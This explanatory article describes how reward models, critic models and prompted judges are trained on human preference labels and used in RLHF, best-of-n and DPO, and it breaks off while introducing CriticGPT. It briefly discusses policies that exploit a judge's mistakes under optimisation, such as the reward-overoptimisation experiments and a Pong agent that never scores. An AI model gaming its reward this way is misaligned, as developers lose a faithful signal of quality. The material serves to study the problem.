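# Reward models and critic models as automatic judges of AI outputs, compared with human preference labels

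## What are learned judges and human preference labels, and how are they used together?

A language model can write many responses to the same prompt, and people like some better than others. Developers collect preference labels, each of which records which of two or more responses to a prompt a person thinks is better. They then train a second neural network on the labels to predict which response a person would choose. This network is a learned judge, the general term for a trained model that scores or compares outputs. Developers use learned judges to pick the best of several responses, rank competing models and provide the signal for training new ones. Learned judges became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores from a judge.

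Training uses far more scores than people can supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people to compare examples from less than 1% of the system's behaviour, fitted a model to those comparisons and used it to score the rest.

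The gap is also wide for language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, which took labellers thousands of hours. Their reinforcement learning then ran for 1 million episodes, each of which needed a score for a new summary. Choosing among finished responses can require even more scores. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) scored up to 60,000 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one.

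### One prompt, from label to policy

The summarisation project is a useful example because every step is on record. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that they had already fine-tuned to imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including this model and the original poster, and sent them to paid labellers in pairs. In one post, a 20-year-old man asked for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. A pair for this post might contain the poster's own summary, which says that he is terrified, and the model's, which says that he met the girl a few days ago.

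Before comparing two summaries of a post, the labeller wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post. This brings out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were in that choice. Most pairs went to only one labeller.

Suppose the labeller chose the model's summary. That choice is one preference label. The researchers used tens of thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a learned judge that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that produces this number, and adjusted the weights so that the summary people chose tended to get the higher number.

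The remaining step needs no labellers. The policy, the model that produces the responses, also began as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole text, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Posts for this stage need neither a label nor a human-written summary of the right length, so the researchers could use about 288,000 of them, compared with 123,000 for the imitation stage. The trained policy's summary of the beach post mentioned the request for tips, the writer's nerves, and the cycling, which both earlier summaries had left out.

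Developers can then collect labels on the new policy's outputs and repeat the process. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same loop for general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To get more comparisons from each labelling task, they had people rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model's training data held relatively few optimised responses like those it would later have to score.

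### Kinds of judge

A reward model gives a score without reasons. A critic model is a learned judge that writes an assessment before, or instead of, giving a score. It might write that a summary omits the bicycle trip and then rate the summary 3 out of 5. A prompted judge is a general language model, with no special training in evaluation, that a developer prompts to evaluate outputs.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "generative reward models" for both general models prompted to write critiques and models trained to write them, and "semi-scalar reward models" for models that combine a critique with a number. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators, lists prompted judges separately from generative reward models. The examples below come from the *RubricBench* list.

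| Kind of judge | What it returns | Special training as a judge | Usual name elsewhere | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One number | Yes | Scalar reward model | ArmoRM, InternLM2-Reward, Tulu-3-RM |
| Critic model | A written assessment, often with a score or a choice | Yes | Generative reward model | Nemotron-GenRM, Nemotron-BRRM, RM-R1 |
| Prompted judge | Whatever the prompt asks for | No | LLM-as-a-judge | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini-3-Flash |

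"Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, a network that estimates, partway through a task, how much more reward the policy will collect. The training algorithm compares this estimate with the reward received to see whether the policy did better than expected. A critic model differs from a value function because it assigns scores rather than forecasting them. The two are easy to confuse because one project often contains both a judge and a value function. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., for example, started their value functions as copies of their reward models.

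### Three uses of a judge

The simplest use of a learned judge is to rank responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights, but each request requires enough computing to generate n responses.

Reinforcement learning moves the computation into training. Much of the work on RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO samples a batch of responses and uses the judge's scores and the value function to work out which word choices turned out better than expected. It makes those choices more probable and those that turned out worse less probable. A clipping rule keeps each update small. At the usual setting, the objective stops increasing once a good choice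 is 20% more probable than it was when the batch was sampled.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can train the policy directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities, compared with the frozen copy's, serve as the score.

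DPO needs no judge when people supply the preference pairs. Developers use a judge when they want pairs for prompts that nobody has labelled. The policy generates several responses, the judge scores them, and the developer takes a high-scoring response as the preferred one and a low-scoring response as the rejected one. Wu describes using language models instead of people to generate preference data as a way to reduce the cost of human labelling.

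All three methods shift the responses away from what the original model would have produced. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far. Write π for the optimised policy and π₀ for the policy it started as. For a prompt x and responses y,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. A value of 0 means the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, the optimised policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the original. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so moving the responses further from the original model takes a rapidly growing number of samples.

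In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty for this drift from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their β was 0.05. A summary that had become 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start would therefore lose about 0.35 points. On their reward model's scale, that is the difference between an even chance of winning a comparison and a 59% chance. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to gain reward, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

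Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single kind of response and to keep its outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data. PPO's clipping rule does not serve these purposes because it limits each update only relative to a recent version of the policy, and many small updates can still add up to a large change.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

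Experiments on judges need two measurements. The proxy score comes from the judge that the researchers are optimising against. The gold score is whatever measure they treat as true quality.

Human votes are the obvious gold score, and Stiennon and colleagues used them by having labellers compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. But studies that need many precise measurements would require an enormous number of votes. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then used the large model to score the responses produced by optimising against the proxies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, kept this design but used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies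 with 0.6 to 4 billion. Where a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a correctness check can serve as the gold score instead.

These gold scores are not interchangeable. An experiment with a gold reward model measures how well one model's scores track another's, and only assumes that people would agree with the larger model. The gold model is also more consistent than human labellers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas human labellers often disagree about the same pair.

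### A short history

The current form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and video games, in which Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarisation in 2020. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds, using labels from about 40 contractors, and produced InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. Judges that write out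 their reasoning came next, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces their development from prompting general models, through fine-tuning on examples and preferences, to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. According to Lambert, preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

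Throughout this history, developers have relied on judges' scores matching the choices that people would make. The most direct test is whether a judge agrees with people on a fixed set of outputs they have already labelled. A harder test is whether it still agrees with them on outputs selected for their high scores, because optimisation favours whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on behaviour from the start of training, with labels computed from the true reward, the resulting Pong player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to extremely long rallies.

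## How does a reward model turn human comparisons into a score?

A reward model is a language model with a different last step. An ordinary language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of several thousand numbers at each one. Its output layer converts the latest vector into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, placed this layer at the token that marks the end of the response, where the vector can reflect the whole prompt and response. Scoring a response this way takes about as much computing as generating one token, while a judge that first writes out its reasons can need to generate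 hundreds.

Preference labels record choices and not scores, so developers need an assumption that connects the two.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r_A and response B has the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))] = σ(r_A − r_B).

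Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r_A) gives the second. Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95.

The curve can also be derived by assuming that a person perceives the difference in quality between two responses with some random error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the perceived difference has a logistic distribution centred on the difference between the two scores. A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model.

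Training looks for the weights that make the collected labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log [1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)].

This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out.

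Suppose the model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, it predicts that a person will choose the first summary with probability 0.69. If the labeller did choose it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training changes the weights to widen the gap between the scores. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training changes the weights to reverse the gap. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability that the model gave to the summary the labeller rejected. The slope is therefore 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so an unexpected label has a stronger effect on the gap than an expected one.

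If all the labels on a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, but it never reaches zero. A large gap can therefore mean that people would almost always agree, or that training ran for a long time on a pair with only one label.

The same calculation works for material other than text. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which deals with models that answer questions about images and videos, describes the standard reward model as a language model with a linear output layer and the same loss. The prompt includes the image or video. More than 50 annotators spent two months producing the project's 120,000 ranked pairs, and a question that called for a long answer about an image took over eight minutes on average. Reward models for generated images, such as ImageReward and HPSv3, also learn from people's choices between images made for the same prompt.

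### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Take any function c(x) of the prompt x and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 therefore fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and the added constant can differ between prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *HelpSteer2* that a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. The scores also have no fixed range. On one benchmark, the best reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

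Each prompt's constant does not affect best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. But a developer who filters a dataset by a fixed threshold, such as discarding every response that scores below zero, may discard whole prompts whose constant happens to be low. In reinforcement learning, the constant adds noise to the reward unless the algorithm removes it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a method that cancels the constant by sampling four responses per prompt and comparing each score with the average of the other three.

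### Ties and circular preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between two outcomes, so it can't represent a labeller who finds two responses equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions that allow ties, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). Each adds a parameter that sets how much probability goes to ties. In Davidson's version, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. If the parameter is set so that the tie probability equals that mean, a response with a score of 1.2 beats one with a score of 0.4 in 47% of comparisons, loses in 21% and ties in 32%.

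Developers more often keep ties out of the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators six degrees of preference, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for equal quality, because they wanted people to look closely at small differences. They excluded the 22% of samples in which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero. Zhang and colleagues had annotators break ties by hand. When all the responses were good, an annotator wrote a version with deliberate errors to use as the rejected response, and when all were poor, an annotator supplied a correct answer. These steps produce training pairs with a clear preference but leave few examples of responses that people consider equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preferences.

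Inconsistency is a harder problem. The formula allows for some of it, since a person who picks A over B 69% of the time fits a score gap of 0.8, but it can't represent cycles of preference. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict an even split on every pair, even though two thirds of the labellers agree on each pair.

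*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive, meaning that a preference for A over B and for B over C always comes with a preference for A over C. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter, because it also requires the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B to equal the gap between their scores, r_A − r_B. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this to derive a test, in which the log odds around any circle of comparisons must add up to zero. For the three labellers above, each step has odds of 2 to 1, so the total is 3 × 0.69, or 2.08, instead of zero.

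Even one person's comparisons can form a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes circles to people judging different pairs on different qualities, such as accuracy for one pair and tone for the next. Developers fit the formula whether or not the data passes the test, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that people would give on careful reflection. Data with a steady bias towards concise answers or familiar formats can still pass the test because the bias is consistent, so a reward model can represent it exactly and count it as quality. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) surveys methods that drop scores and estimate the probability of each preference directly, without assuming that preferences are transitive.

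### When annotators disagree

A reward model usually sees the prompt and the response but not who chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how this affects a model trained on labels from people with different tastes. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, or use the space for something else. Most customers who give feedback come from richer families and prefer responses that leave the grant out.

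Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what the model loses. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and each group values the two responses as follows.

| | Mentions the grant | Omits the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Value to well-off students (80%) | 4 | 5 |
| Value to low-income students (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| Average value | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Share who prefer it | 20% | 80% |

The response that mentions the grant has the higher average value. But students choose the response that omits it by 4 to 1, so the reward model scores the omission log 4, or 1.39 points, higher. A policy that maximises this reward will leave the grant out for everyone. The labels would be the same if low-income students valued the information at 0.1 instead of 10, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. The score gap would also be the same if every student were undecided and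 chose the omission 80% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. With unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree when differences between people act like random noise spread equally over all the responses. Ranking by average value isn't always better, because it can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. Borda count also has a weakness known from elections, where voters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

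Their experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. Each test pair contained a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, which is harmful text that a chatbot produced in response to a trick prompt. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the jailbroken response 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% with only the helpfulness labels and 25.1% with both kinds mixed. The researchers then trained a model on the mixed data to predict a spread of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the spread, which cut the rate to 13.4%. This model agreed with the human helpfulness labels on 66.2% of pairs, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same mixture.

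*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Collecting more comparisons of two responses would therefore not reveal which annotators disagree with each other.

Data cleaning can remove minority opinions before training begins. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked three to five annotators about most pairs, kept the three most similar answers, and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely. They also removed pairs whose answers averaged close to zero. Together, these steps raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Many of the removed answers were probably careless. But if four annotators like a response and the fifth strongly dislikes it for a good reason, the procedure deletes the fifth annotator's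 answer.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

Asking people to rate each response separately avoids some of these problems. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), annotators rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept these attributes for its successor, in which at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. Their reward model outputs five scores instead of one and is trained to minimise the squared error between these scores and the ratings.

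A helpfulness score of 4 then means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a developer can filter a dataset by a score threshold. A separate output for verbosity helps the model distinguish length from quality. Squared error pushes the model towards the average rating, so a model trained on ratings in the student example would favour mentioning the grant, if both groups used the scale in the same way.

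That condition is hard to meet. Early in the *HelpSteer2* project, agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 on the kappa scale. Clearer guidelines, extra annotators and heavy filtering, which removed about half of all the annotations, raised it to 0.79. Agreement on coherence and complexity also rose, but only to about 0.43. The five attributes also overlap, since ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. Whole-number ratings are coarse, too. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected comparisons for the same responses, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

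Because the same responses had both kinds of label, the researchers could compare the two fairly. They trained models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of responses, each with one designated as better. The model trained on helpfulness ratings chose correctly in 93.0% of cases and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in 91.5%. The Bradley-Terry model reached 92.7% when they multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Starting from the ratings model and then training on comparisons gave 93.7%. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little on a test of this size. The format of the labels seems to matter less than whether training uses the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

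### What makes good training data

Many of the "human" preferences in public datasets come from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people still contribute. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and checked them in two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of labels, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong and added them to the next round. The second stage, which involved no people, kept pairs whose labels matched the reward model's predictions and used language models to judge the rest again. About 26 million pairs remained.

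Checking the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve results over the small starting dataset. In a separate test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples closed part of the gap.

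How annotators judged the responses also made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between batches of data. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators were given notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they also had to check factual claims with search engines and run code to see if it worked. The better labels thus reflected what annotators could verify more than what they liked at first sight. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, which favours such labels. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

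In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) varied the rest of the training setup across 120 reward models. They scored the models on a benchmark whose correct answers come mostly from verification programs, language-model checks and manual review instead of preference votes. Their two data mixtures were Tulu, which has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork, which has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best average score for each combination.

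| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Combining the two mixtures helped every time, partly because the Tulu data was better for spotting factual errors and the Skywork data was better for safety and for noticing off-topic answers. The starting model mattered about as much as the data. With both mixtures, a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, about 8 points below one built on the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The starting model's skills also carry over to the reward model. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times as large. Developers had usually trained on the data only once for fear of overfitting, but 8 of the 18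 best models were trained on it twice. Each figure is the best of several runs, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

The choice of pairs to label is another part of the recipe. If every rejected response is obviously bad, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, a reward model may learn to recognise refusals and formatting but not subtle falsehoods. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed a common way of making pairs, in which a developer samples n responses, takes the best as the chosen one and takes a random or the worst one as rejected. In a simplified version with an error-free labeller and an independently drawn rejected response, they found the reward that the Bradley-Terry loss recovers. It puts all responses in the right order, but the gaps depend on n. If no single response is very likely, the gap between two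 responses is about

(n − 1) × log (F_A / F_B),

where F is the share of sampled responses that are no better than the one in question. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th, the gap is 0.7 points with n = 2 and 10.4 with n = 16. The quality of the two responses has not changed, only the way the developer collected the pairs.

Wide gaps are easier to learn from few labels. But as n grows, nearly every pair contains one of the best responses, and few pairs compare middling ones. The researchers therefore recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful. In a test with a reward model standing in for human labellers, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 worked as well for training as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, but required generating twice as many responses. In simulated data with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. This advantage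 for small n did not appear with real text. For safety, adding more low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) choose which existing pairs to send to annotators. Their method keeps a range of plausible values for the difference between the two responses' scores. If the whole range lies above zero, the order is already clear and another label adds little, even if the range is wide. If the range includes zero, the pair is worth labelling. This favours near-ties, the kind of pair that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed as noise. Which policy suits a developer depends on the labelling budget. Zhao and Jun assume that repeated labels on a close pair will eventually reveal which response is better, but a developer who can afford only a few labels per pair may learn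 mostly that people disagree.

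## How do critics that write out their judgement work, and does the writing help?

A critic model can base its verdict on a calculation or a list of faults it has already written, because a language model reads back its own text as it writes. Critic designs differ in where the final score comes from and in how much of the training data comes from people.

### A scoring layer that reads a critique

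The design closest to an ordinary reward model keeps the language model's usual output layer and adds a scoring layer beside it. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes such a judge, called CLoud. Given a prompt and a response, CLoud writes a critique, and the scoring layer then computes a score from all three texts.

To build CLoud, the researchers first fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to imitate a stronger model's critiques. They then had the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every training response, and trained the scoring layer on those critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss. Using the model's own critiques matters because they are the only ones the scoring layer receives after training. To test this, the researchers had the 8-billion-parameter judge pick the best of 16 responses to each of 500 difficult requests. Training the scoring layer on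 the stronger model's critiques instead cut the win rate by 3.31 points, which is more than CLoud's 1.84-point lead over an ordinary reward model on the same test.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat the ordinary reward model by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. The training used no human labels. Llama-3.1-405B provided the critiques and preference labels and also judged the best-of-16 comparisons, so the win rates measure how well CLoud predicts Llama's choices.

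For the *MM-RLHF* project on images and videos, Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead started with the reasons that human annotators gave for their ratings, and trained the language layer on enhanced versions of them. The scoring layer learns from these reference critiques but receives the model's own critiques in use, a mismatch that Ankner and colleagues found harmful. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* uses no outside critics. The model writes critiques, a filter removes poor ones, and the model then learns to critique and score together. The paper reported accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges.

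Bad critiques can make a reward model less accurate than it is with none. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a reward model built on LLaMA-7B chose correctly in 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs without critiques. Its accuracy rose to 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, but fell to 43.1% with critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With the same weak critiques, the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 71.8% to 73.9%.

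### A score read from the verdict

A generative reward model can do without a scoring layer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) give a language model a problem and a proposed solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the next token as the score:

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | problem x, solution y, question).

The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word because it can rank several solutions that would all receive a "Yes". If "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all the probability, the score is approximately σ(z_Yes − z_No), where z is the raw value that the output layer computes for each token. Each z is a weighted sum of the entries of the same vector, so their difference is too. When this judge answers without writing anything first, it therefore has the same mathematical form as a reward model. Unlike a reward model, it starts with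 an output layer that already distinguishes "Yes" from "No", and it can write before it answers.

In the written version, the critic checks the solution step by step before giving its verdict. In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off those two. The proposed solution counted the two services as $10 together and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary reward model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The critic worked out the price of the bundle, found the error and gave a score of 0.0015. This score was an average over many written checks, 32 by default, because any single check can contain mistakes.

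The critic's training used no preference labels. Each solution counted as right or wrong based on its final answer. A language model that could see a reference solution wrote the checks used as training examples, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct verdict. The model needed the reference solution because guessing gives the correct verdict half the time, so filtering by verdict alone leaves many poor explanations. Using the critic to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On harder competition problems, which were not in the critic's training, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%.

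The same method works for preferences if the critic sees two responses and answers "A" or "B". *Generative Reward Models* (2024) compares several such judges, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Without training, reasoning before answering raised the model's accuracy from 52.3% to 67.8%. After training, it made almost no difference, and an ordinary reward model, a judge that answered at once and the best judge that reasoned first all scored between 73% and 74%.

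### DeepSeek-GRM's criteria and votes

Unlike a mathematical solution, which is right or wrong, an answer to a general request can be good in many ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a critic called DeepSeek-GRM that reads a prompt and one or more responses and writes criteria for that case. It then critiques each response against the criteria and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

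An early experiment showed why the critic needed training to write criteria, since models judged more accurately with a filtered set of criteria than with their own. On difficult chat examples, an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was right 59.1% of the time with no criteria, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered set. GPT-4o was right 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% of the time, respectively. The filter kept criteria that had already led GPT-4o to the right answer, so the results with filtered criteria overstate how accurate a judge could be without knowing the answers.

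Training had two stages and did not require people to write critiques. In the first, the researchers sampled three judgements of each example, discarded those that picked the wrong response, and dropped examples that the model always got right. They fine-tuned the critic on what remained. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the critic gave its highest score to the response labelled as best and −1 otherwise. The labels came from several sources, including human comparisons from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, pairs labelled by a model, and mathematical solutions checked by a program.

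The critic votes by judging the same responses several times, in shuffled order and with new criteria each time, and a program adds up the scores. The totals also separate close responses, since two answers that both receive a 7 in one judgement may total 221 and 209 over 32 judgements. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32, so most of the gain came from the first eight. Without the criteria, accuracy with eight votes was 68.0%. Adding a second model that discards weak judgements before the vote raised accuracy with 32 votes to 72.8%.

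### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

J1 and RM-R1, two critics from 2025, also learn by reinforcement learning to reason before a verdict that a program compares with a label. J1, like DeepSeek-GRM, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each example, the critic writes a group of judgements, and each one receives a reward r. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

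If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight judgements are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct judgement then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the text of the correct judgements more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight verdicts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the example has no effect. Computing the reward requires only a label, so developers can reuse preference data that contains no explanations.

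*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter critic to judge stories. The untrained critic agreed with the labels in 60.0% of pairs. Imitating the reasoning of a model eight times its size raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes, so people influenced them only indirectly.

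J1 also trains for consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. Raychev and colleagues gave their critics a bonus for this consistency but later worked out that it had no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled this out.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used written critiques to help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. The critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. It read a programming question and an answer, then quoted passages from the code and commented on them.

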